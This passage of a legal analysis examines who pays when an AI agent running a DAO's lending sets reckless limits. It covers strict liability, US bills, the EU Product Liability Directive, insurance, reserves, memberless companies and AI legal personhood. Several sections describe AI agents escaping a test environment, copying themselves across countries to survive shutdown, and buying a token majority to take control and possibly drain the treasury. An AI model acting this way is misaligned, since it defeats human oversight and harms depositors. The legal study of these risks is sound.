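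Strict liability is harder to apply to lending, because even good lenders make some bad loans. If the DAO were strictly liable for every loss, it would be guaranteeing every borrower's debt. A workable rule has to distinguish losses caused by a malfunctioning AI agent from ordinary loan losses, so a court would need a standard for sound lending limits. Setting that standard would raise many of the same questions as deciding what counts as reasonable care.

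### Strict liability in current American law

American courts already impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities and for defective products, but neither rule fits the depositors' loss. The Restatement (Third) of Torts applies the first rule only to activities that carry a highly significant risk of physical harm even when people take reasonable care, and reckless lending limits don't physically injure anyone.

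In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let a mother treat a chatbot app as a product in her lawsuit over the death of her son, who had used it. But California's supreme court excluded purely financial loss from strict product liability in *Seely v. White Motor Co.* (1965). Seely's new truck bounced so badly that he could not use it normally for his hauling business, and he recovered his lost profits only because the manufacturer had given him a warranty. The depositors have no warranty from the developer.

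Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks courts are generally unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law. That weakens the Trump administration's case for relying on existing liability law instead of new rules. According to Stanciuc, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Existing law mostly doesn't make AI makers liable for a loss like the depositors' unless someone proves fault.

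### Weil's damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes treating the building and deployment of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, so that developers would pay for the harm it causes however careful they were. Some disasters would be too large for any company to pay for, so the threat of a later lawsuit would do little to deter them. Weil would therefore charge developers for that risk in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases that could have gone much worse.

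Suppose one in every 10,000 failures of a certain kind would cause $1 trillion of damage. That averages $100 million per failure in harm that nobody will pay for. If a model failed in this way and did only $1 million of damage, its developer would owe $1 million in compensation and about $100 million in punitive damages.

Weil's proposal faces several obstacles in American law. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice, fraud or similar conduct, and Weil would drop that requirement. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court wrote that few awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in this example is 100 times the compensation. California bars insurers from paying punitive damages under *PPG Industries v. Transamerica* (1999), so a developer could not insure against them there. The award also depends on the estimated chance of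 catastrophe. Nobody can measure a one-in-10,000 chance from a few incidents, and an expert who put it at one in 1,000 would multiply the award by ten.

The punitive damages Weil proposes would probably add little to the depositors' case, because a bad lending limit is weak evidence that a model could cause a catastrophe. His proposed strict liability could help them, but only if a court or legislature extended it to purely financial loss.

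### Bills in Congress

The draft CLAIM Act comes closest to strict liability in the economists' sense. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it in October 2026. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The depositors look like third parties because they never dealt with the developer. Their claim would depend mostly on whether "harm" includes purely financial loss. If it does, they could claim the full $10 million from the developer without proving what it should have done differently.

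The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, is narrower. It would make both developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents, in civil and criminal law, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that supporters expect this to give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue AI agents. But as Stanciuc describes the bill, developers are liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. A court would have to decide what limits were reasonable, much as in a negligence case. The bill could help a rival whose servers the lending DAO's AI agent had hacked, but not depositors who lost money on bad loans.

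The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). About two weeks earlier, on November 19, the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs announced an outline in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy is the draft's only Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

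Lawyers would argue about the word "unintended". The contributor company meant the AI agent to set lending limits, but not reckless ones. If "unintended" means any result that nobody wanted, the rule covers almost every mistake an AI agent makes, but if it means actions outside the assigned task, the rule covers a break-in and not a bad limit. A lending limit is also hard to describe as an action *against* depositors.

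Two other Senate proposals borrow more from product liability. According to the defense lawyers' blog Drug & Device Law (2025), the AI LEAD Act of 2025 would let claimants sue for negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, or a defect that makes a product unreasonably dangerous. Only the last is strict liability, and the claimant still has to prove a defect. The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would also allow strict liability claims. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), the draft covers financial harm, which makes it unusually promising for the depositors.

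A strictly liable developer can still pass the cost to someone else. Many software contracts require business customers to reimburse the supplier for claims, so the developer might pay the depositors and then recover the money from the contributor company. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, would make developers of the most capable models strictly liable and void contracts that force others to cover that liability. The bill would also ban forced arbitration and liability waivers, and give victims six years to sue after discovering an injury. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026.

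### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union has adopted a strict liability rule for software. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that businesses place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether customers download it or use it over the internet. A claimant must prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

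The manufacturer is liable even if it took all reasonable care. It can avoid liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, although member states may remove that defense in some cases. "Manufacturer" includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, and anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service. An AI developer could therefore be a manufacturer, and so could a DAO that retrains a model. If national law doesn't recognize an unregistered DAO as a legal person, a claimant would have to name the people behind it.

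The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a volunteer who publishes a model as a hobby is not liable under it. A business that builds the model into a commercial product can be liable for defects the model already had. The lending DAO charges borrowers interest, so it would struggle to call its own use noncommercial.

The directive does not cover the depositors' kind of loss. It compensates individuals for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, and destroyed or corrupted data. It excludes property and data used only for professional purposes, and its preamble states that purely financial loss does not trigger liability. The depositors might argue that their crypto-assets are property, but the tokens still exist in the hands of borrowers who won't repay. The blockchain data is also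 intact, since it records every transfer correctly. A depositor would have a better argument if the AI agent had sent tokens to an address for which nobody holds a key, because those tokens would effectively be gone.

National law fills the gap, and results differ by country. France's general rule on fault covers purely financial loss, while Germany's usually requires injury to a protected interest such as health or property. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help claimants in fault-based suits by giving them access to evidence and letting courts presume a causal link in some cases. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. The proposal had covered the faults of AI users as well as developers, according to *Who's Liable for AI Harms* in the newsletter Material Tech. It might have helped depositors suing the contributor company in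 a French court, but they would still have had to prove fault.

### The missing $4 million

The table applies each rule to the lending DAO, assuming that nobody was careless, the treasury has paid its $6 million, and the AI agent runs on a commercial model as supplied.

| Rule | Who is liable | What triggers liability | Can the depositors recover the missing $4 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weil's proposal | Developer | Harm from advanced AI | Only if it extends to financial loss |
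| CLAIM Act draft | Developer | Harm by the developer's AI agent | Yes, if harm includes financial loss |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developer and operator | Hacking | No |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Developer | Unintended action against a third party | Doubtful |
| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act draft | Developer | Several grounds, including strict liability | Possibly |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturer | Defect causing injury, property damage or data loss | No |

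The depositors do best where the developer is liable, because the developer is the defendant most able to pay. They can lose that advantage if the DAO modifies an open model, which anyone can download and change. If the contributor company retrains such a model on old loan records, for example, the original developer will blame the retraining. The developer may also be a university or a foreign company that the depositors cannot easily sue.

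Several of these rules would then treat the modifier as the developer. The EU directive does so for substantial changes, and Barnes & Thornburg describe a similar provision in the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act draft. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), the AI LEAD Act would make a business that uses AI liable for unauthorized modification or misuse, but let it seek dismissal if the developer is available and solvent. That request would probably fail when the developer is an anonymous group that gave its model away.

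If the contributor company made the changes on its own account and can pay only $1 million, the depositors are still $3 million short. If the company acted for the DAO and a court treats the DAO as the modifier, the DAO owes the debt. If the DAO is a partnership, the depositors could then collect the missing $4 million from the venture fund, even though neither the fund nor anyone else had been careless. If it is a valid DUNA, they could collect only from the treasury.

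Strict liability for developers could push the riskiest users towards open models, because commercial developers would raise their prices to cover expected claims while open models would stay free to download. A DAO with a small treasury and limited liability would have little to lose by switching, but its depositors could no longer sue a commercial developer, their richest potential defendant.

### Insurance

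Compulsory insurance is the standard remedy for defendants who can't pay. The law could require anyone who runs an AI agent that controls deposits to carry $10 million of cover. If premiums matched the average loss, the small contractor with $1.2 million would pay $500,000 a year without the test and $100,000 with it, so it would now have good reason to spend $50,000 on testing. An insurer would probably also have asked why the lending DAO's proposal had no lending cap.

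Compulsory insurance encourages testing only if the insurer can check the tests. If it can't, it has to charge careful and careless operators the same premium, and the policy removes the contractor's remaining reason to test. In a 2005 article, Shavell compared compulsory insurance with a rule that only parties with enough assets may take part, and found that the asset rule can be better when insurers cannot observe care. However, the asset rule also shuts out small operators, including careful ones.

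Even a premium that covers only expected losses could take much of a lender's profit. A lender with $10 million of deposits and a 2% margin earns $200,000 a year. After spending $50,000 on tests and $100,000 on insurance, it keeps $50,000, and less once the insurer adds its own costs and profit to the premium. Some DAOs would stop lending through AI agents. By the reasoning behind strict liability, they should stop if their profits don't cover the risk.

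Legislators would also have to decide who must buy the policy. An unregistered DAO may struggle to sign one and can start lending without any government's permission. If insurance were a condition of registering as a DUNA, the requirement would reach only the DAOs that register, and might discourage others from doing so. The contributor company is a more practical choice. The EU's main crypto-asset regulation already requires licensed firms to hold minimum capital, insurance or a comparable guarantee, but it doesn't apply to crypto lending.

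Under the US Price-Anderson Act, the operator of a large nuclear reactor buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all such operators pay into a shared pool, which brings total coverage to roughly $16 billion. AI developers could fund a similar pool for losses too large for one insurer. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Liability Report* (2025) compares no-fault compensation of this kind with ordinary lawsuits and with immunity for companies that adopt safeguards. A fund could pay depositors quickly and without a trial, but careful developers would subsidize careless ones unless each developer's contribution depended on its risk.

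Voluntary insurance is hard to rely on because insurers have begun to exclude AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. These would make little difference to the depositors, since general liability policies mainly cover injury and property damage. The depositors' loss would normally fall under the contributor company's professional liability policy. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for those policies, which would remove cover for almost any claim connected with the use of AI. A DAO should therefore read the exclusions in a contractor's policies before hiring the contractor.

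Some specialists sell the missing cover. In 2025 the insurance startup Armilla began offering a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's, for losses that occur when an AI system performs worse than expected. That policy might help if an update caused the lending agent to make reckless loans, but not if initial tests had already shown that it would. Nexus Mutual, a member-owned alternative to an insurer, sells cover against failures in smart contracts. That cover probably doesn't extend to an AI agent's bad decision if the smart contract carries out the decision as written.

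A policy can also provide less compensation than its limit suggests. Suppose the contributor company has $3 million of professional cover and its legal fees count towards the limit, as they often do. After $500,000 in fees, $2.5 million is left for the depositors, which would reduce their $4 million shortfall to $1.5 million. They would still have to prove negligence, because a liability policy pays only what the company owes.

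### Collateral and reserves

A DAO can also set money aside as collateral before anything goes wrong. This suits DAOs well because a claimant can collect the collateral without finding its anonymous owner. The contributor company could lock $1 million in a smart contract for as long as it runs the AI agent, plus 90 days for late claims. The contract should pay only the claims that a court or an independent arbitrator finds valid, because token holders would be judging their own case if they voted on them.

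DAOs already use reserves for other risks. Aave's Umbrella system, launched in 2025, pays users to lock up assets that its code can take if borrowers leave debts unpaid. It covers only those debts, so it did not compensate users whose sound loans Aave's contracts liquidated in March 2026. MakerDAO, which ran a dollar-linked token, instead raised money after a market crash in March 2020 left it about $5 million short. It created and sold new governance tokens, which reduced every existing holder's share of the DAO, so the holders bore the loss without a lawsuit.

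That method works only while investors want the token. A scandal over an AI agent could crash the token's price just when the DAO needs to sell, and a reserve held in the same token would lose value too. If half of the lending DAO's $6 million treasury consisted of its own tokens and their price fell by 80%, the treasury would shrink to $3.6 million and the depositors' shortfall would grow from $4 million to $6.4 million. Reserves should therefore be in assets whose value does not depend on the DAO, such as ETH or a dollar stablecoin.

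Xu suggests that AI agents with no assets could stake their reputation instead. A blockchain would record it as a score for past performance, and a default would lower the score. This might deter an operator who depends on repeat business. But it doesn't compensate anyone, and an operator with a ruined score could start again under a new identity.

A reserve is more useful if it also limits what the AI agent can do. Suppose the contributor company locks up $1 million and the DAO sets aside $2 million from its treasury. The smart contract could then impose the lending cap the proposal lacked, by blocking any new loan that would bring the total the agent has at risk above $3 million. The holders could raise that cap only by adding to the reserve.

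## AI agents that no person controls

A locked reserve can pay depositors even if nobody can find the contributor company, but most of the other remedies need a person or a company to sue. There may be neither if an AI agent holds governance tokens and votes them on its own behalf, if an organization's human members all leave while its software keeps running, or if an agent earns its own money, rents its own servers and copies itself.

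AI agents have so far operated only partly outside human control. Event Horizon's AI agents cast real votes in Arbitrum's DAO, but the DAO had lent the voting power to a pool that people ran. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped their test environment, but they still belonged to OpenAI. Lawyers have only imagined a business that keeps running after its last member leaves, although one law professor has tested a step towards it. In November 2026 Lopez knew of no documented AI agent that funds and copies itself, but saw no technical obstacle to one. Xu describes how such an agent could sell services for cryptocurrency and spend the proceeds on computing power and electricity.

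### Who owns an AI agent's tokens

An AI agent can't be a partner, just as it can't be a DUNA's administrator, because a partnership needs two or more "persons", a word that covers companies but not software. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) gives the standard view that an algorithm is property and so cannot own property. *How to Sue a Robot* (Michalski, 2018) concludes that claimants therefore have to sue someone other than the algorithm.

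Someone could put an AI agent in control of two companies and have them sign a partnership agreement. LoPucki thinks the partnership would be valid because each company is a legal person. A claimant could sue both companies, but they might own nothing.

Without such companies, the tokens in an AI agent's account must belong to somebody else or to nobody. Ownership is easy to determine when a contributor company buys tokens with its own money and gives the AI agent the keys. The company owns the tokens, as it would own shares a trading program bought for it.

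In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) objects to the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that nobody owns an AI agent that another AI agent creates without being told to. Fagan argues that ownerless AI agents could escape tax and undercut those with owners. He would give a traceable AI agent to its creator under the doctrine of accession, which assigns ownership by connection, as when a cow's owner also owns its calf. If nobody can trace the creator, the AI agent would go to whoever has exclusive use of the server it runs on. On a shared cloud service, it would go to the first person to decrypt it and take custody. The government could pay a bounty if capturing the AI agent cost more than it was worth.

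Fagan's proposed rules would determine who gets the AI agent, but not who pays for what it has already done. Someone who captured its tokens would be at most a new partner, and new partners don't personally owe old debts. Making them pay those debts would help the depositors, but it would also discourage people from looking for the AI agent.

### A company with no members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, found a way to give software most of the powers of a company without changing any statute. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, first proposed it, and Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, breaks it into four steps:

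1. A founder forms a limited liability company (LLC) and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement, the company's internal contract, which commits the company to do whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. The founder transfers the software and the machines it runs on to the company.
4. The founder resigns, and the company has no members.

The software is still property, but it now belongs to a company that it directs. The company can buy a house, sign contracts and hire a lawyer. Bayern's example is a network of vending machines whose software pays people in bitcoin to keep the machines stocked.

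The founder's resignation is the weak point. Under the model LLC statute that several states have adopted, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern replies that the operating agreement can override this rule, because the statute does not list it as mandatory. Scherer (2018) rejected the whole arrangement in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*. According to Bayern, Scherer argues that a company without members is no longer an LLC, since New York defines an LLC as an organization of "one or more persons", and that courts would refuse such an absurd result.

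Bayern answers that a definition doesn't override a statute's working rules, and that Virginia already lets people form an LLC before it has any members. The Virginia example supports him less than he suggests, because it is ordinary for a company to wait for its first member but not to be designed never to have another. His stronger argument is that dissolution wouldn't end the company at once, because a dissolved company continues to exist while someone winds up its affairs, which can take years.

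He also has a version that avoids the 90-day rule. The founder forms two companies, makes each a member of the other and then resigns from both, so neither is ever without a member. LoPucki doubts that the statutes allow a company with no members at all, but accepts that the pair could work. He also formed a Delaware corporation whose charter replaced the board of directors with an LLC as manager. The state's filing office accepted it, but a judge might still object. Wyoming requires a natural person in control, which would be an obstacle there, but the founder could form the company in a more permissive state.

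An organization can also have human members who are unable to change anything. Bayern imagines a company with 1,000 members picked at random, where any change needs 990 votes and the founder has paid 20 members always to vote no, so no change can pass. The lending DAO could reach a similar position by accident. If its rules required half of all tokens to vote before anyone could revoke the AI agent's mandate, the AI agent would remain in charge for as long as turnout stayed at 40%.

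A claimant can sue a memberless company like any other, and the company loses by default if its software does not arrange for a lawyer to defend it. Bayern accepts that a founder who set an unreasonably dangerous system running could also be liable for negligence.

### Whether liability would deter it

LoPucki calls companies run only by software "algorithmic entities" and thinks they would be dangerous because threats don't work on them. Bayern had argued that they add little risk, since software can already do almost anything with the help of one willing person. LoPucki replies that such a person can go to prison, lose friends or lose their nerve, while an algorithmic entity can lose only its money.

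A company run by an AI agent is harder to shut down if it has copies, because a court that closed one would leave the rest running. LoPucki found in 2018 that some places would form a company within an hour and others would do so for as little as $70. In his example, ten jurisdictions each have a 90% chance of banning such companies, so a company with a copy in each can expect one copy to survive on average. If the ten decisions are independent, the chance that at least one copy survives is about 65%.

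He wrote that governments would have to regulate the programming of advanced AI, ban algorithmic control of legal entities, make every entity disclose the people behind it, and trace money across borders in real time. He doubted they would, because states and countries earn fees by selling company registrations and compete by asking few questions. He cited an experiment in which the political scientist J.C. Sharman emailed 54 company-formation firms in 22 countries, and 17 were willing to form a company without independent proof of his identity. Congress has since passed a disclosure bill, which became law in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury Department exempted companies formed in the United States.

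Arbel (2026) is more hopeful about deterrence if people own the company. In an "A-corp", AI systems would run the business and humans would own it, so every act would trace back to an owner. The company would also own the computing power the AI systems need for their goals. A large judgment would deprive them of that computing power, which should make them respond to liability as a sensible business does. This is a prediction about how such systems would behave, and it does not apply to software that would sacrifice its own survival to achieve its goal.

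LoPucki's argument matters less to the depositors than it first appears, because it concerns deterrence, which prevents future losses. After a loss, a company with a name, a registered address and a bank account is a better defendant than a program without them.

### Legal personality for AI

A legislature could make an AI agent a legal person directly, without a company. The agent could then own a fund for claimants to claim against, and a public register could give it a fixed identity. Brensing (2026) proposes to achieve legal personhood through existing company forms and is developing a pilot with limited companies in the EU.

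The European Parliament raised the idea in a resolution of February 16, 2017, titled "Civil Law Rules on Robotics". According to *Tool or Colleague?*, it recommended considering "all possible legal solutions", including a specific legal status for robots in the long run. The most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. The resolution was not binding, and the European Commission never proposed such a status. In October 2020 the Parliament took the position that AI systems have no legal personality. Some American legislators want to rule out legal personhood for AI in advance. *Examining Batenka’s Legal Personhood Framework for Models* describes a legal battle over a Utah bill that bars state officials from granting personhood to an AI.

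Baeyaert (2025), in *Beyond Personhood*, sets out the main objection to legal personhood for AI. Developers and the companies that control AI systems could shift blame onto the new legal person and then have less reason to design and test carefully. Courts can hold them liable under existing doctrines, such as strict liability and product liability, without making the AI a person. Baeyaert concedes that these doctrines often assume a clear chain of causation and an identifiable defendant. The objection is therefore convincing for the contributor company, but much less so for an AI agent that has copied itself onto rented servers under nobody's name.

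But legal personality alone wouldn't help in that case either, because somebody has to put money in the agent's fund. Suppose the lending DAO's AI agent were a legal person with $200,000. If it were the only debtor for the missing $4 million, the depositors would collect $200,000 and have no one else to claim against. If they could collect the fund on top of what the human defendants owed, they would be $200,000 better off. The dispute is about whether the agent would replace the human defendants or join them. The depositors should want only the limited form of recognition that Baeyaert favors, which leaves humans ultimately liable.

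### Registries, releasers and seized keys

A registry could identify an AI agent without giving it legal personality. Xia and colleagues describe two proposed Ethereum standards. ERC-8004 sets up registries for an AI agent's identity, its reputation and the validation of its work. ERC-8126 lets AI agents register themselves, with several layers of verification and a risk score from 0 to 100. In November 2026 the Linux Foundation launched the Agent Name Service. Lopez compares it to the domain name system, which, together with security certificates, shows who is behind a website.

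A fixed identity on a blockchain shows that the same account acted twice, but not whom to sue. A useful registry would name a person who agrees to be liable until someone else takes over, much as parking fines go to a car's registered owner. Lopez worries about AI agents that have escaped their owners' control, and such agents have no reason to register their copies. A DAO can partly address this by writing its smart contracts to ignore votes and instructions from unregistered accounts. Posted collateral would cover some of the remaining risk.

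If the registry fails, the depositors can look for whoever released the AI agent. A court can judge whether that person was careless to give it money, server access and no off switch, and California's AB 316 bars the person from arguing in defense that the AI acted autonomously. The claim is weaker when the loss is further removed from the release. If the original AI agent made a copy, and the copy rewrote its own instructions and lost the deposits a year later, the releaser could fairly argue that nobody could have foreseen the loss. Crimes that require intent are even harder to prove. LoPucki expects that prosecutors might prove only that someone was reckless in launching the software.

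A claimant's last resort is the AI agent's own money. Bayern sees no reason why a court shouldn't let people sue an autonomous system directly if the judgment could be enforced, for example by breaking into its server and seizing its keys. Maritime law similarly lets a claimant bring a case against a ship and have it sold to pay the debt. But an AI agent is easier to hide than a ship. If it split $10 million evenly among 20 copies of itself in different countries, each seizure would recover at most $500,000 and might need a separate court order.

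Secure hardware could prevent even a successful raid from recovering the money. Xu's design runs AI agents on chips that keep private keys hidden. The server's owner could stop the agent by cutting the power, but the money might then become permanently inaccessible. Claimants should therefore try to get the keys, or have a stablecoin's issuer freeze the funds, before anyone switches the machine off.

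### An AI agent with 51% of the tokens

Suppose an AI agent has bought 51% of the lending DAO's tokens, while the venture fund and the other named holders have kept theirs. The agent votes itself control of the lending limits, and the depositors lose the same $10 million. The depositors can still sue the DAO and collect the $6 million treasury, because people hold the other 49% of the tokens and a partnership needs only two people.

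How much the human token holders owe depends on who owns the AI agent's tokens. The table is based on the assumptions that every token holder is a partner, that partners share the missing $4 million in proportion to their tokens, and that the contributor company has no tokens except any it holds through the AI agent.

| Party | The contributor company owns the AI agent's tokens | Nobody can trace an owner |
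|---|---|---|
| Contributor company | $2,040,000 | $0 |
| Venture fund, 12% | $480,000 | About $980,000 |
| Small holder, 0.01% | $400 | About $820 |
| Opponent, 2% | $80,000 | About $163,000 |
| Absent holder, 3% | $120,000 | About $245,000 |

When nobody can trace an AI agent's owner, the other liable parties bear the agent's share, so each owes about twice as much. The fund therefore has a strong reason to pay for an investigation to find the owner. Finding the owner helps less if the owner has little money. If the owner were a contributor company that could pay only $1 million, the fund would still owe about $735,000.

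The human holders would object that they could never win a vote against a 51% holder. That objection fails under *Sarcuni*, where every holder counts as a partner, and carries only some weight under *Samuels*, because Judge Chhabria required no more than a right to share in management. If a court accepted the objection from every human holder, the DAO would have no partners, and people could escape liability by letting software buy control. Most judges would probably try to avoid that result by keeping at least the fund in the case.

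Claims based on carelessness also still apply, so the contributor company is liable if it configured the AI agent badly, whoever owns the tokens. The signers can still switch off the lending program, but they can't cancel the AI agent's votes, and the agent could use those votes to replace the signers.

The treasury is now in more danger because a majority holder may be able to vote to transfer the whole $6 million to its own account. If that happened before a court froze the money, the shortfall would grow to $10 million and the fund's share to about $2.45 million.

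The AI agent might also buy the other 49%. The people who sold would still owe their part of the losses that arose while they were partners. Anyone who deposited money after the last sale would have no human partner to sue, and would have to seek compensation from what was left in the treasury, from the signers, or from whoever released and funded the AI agent.
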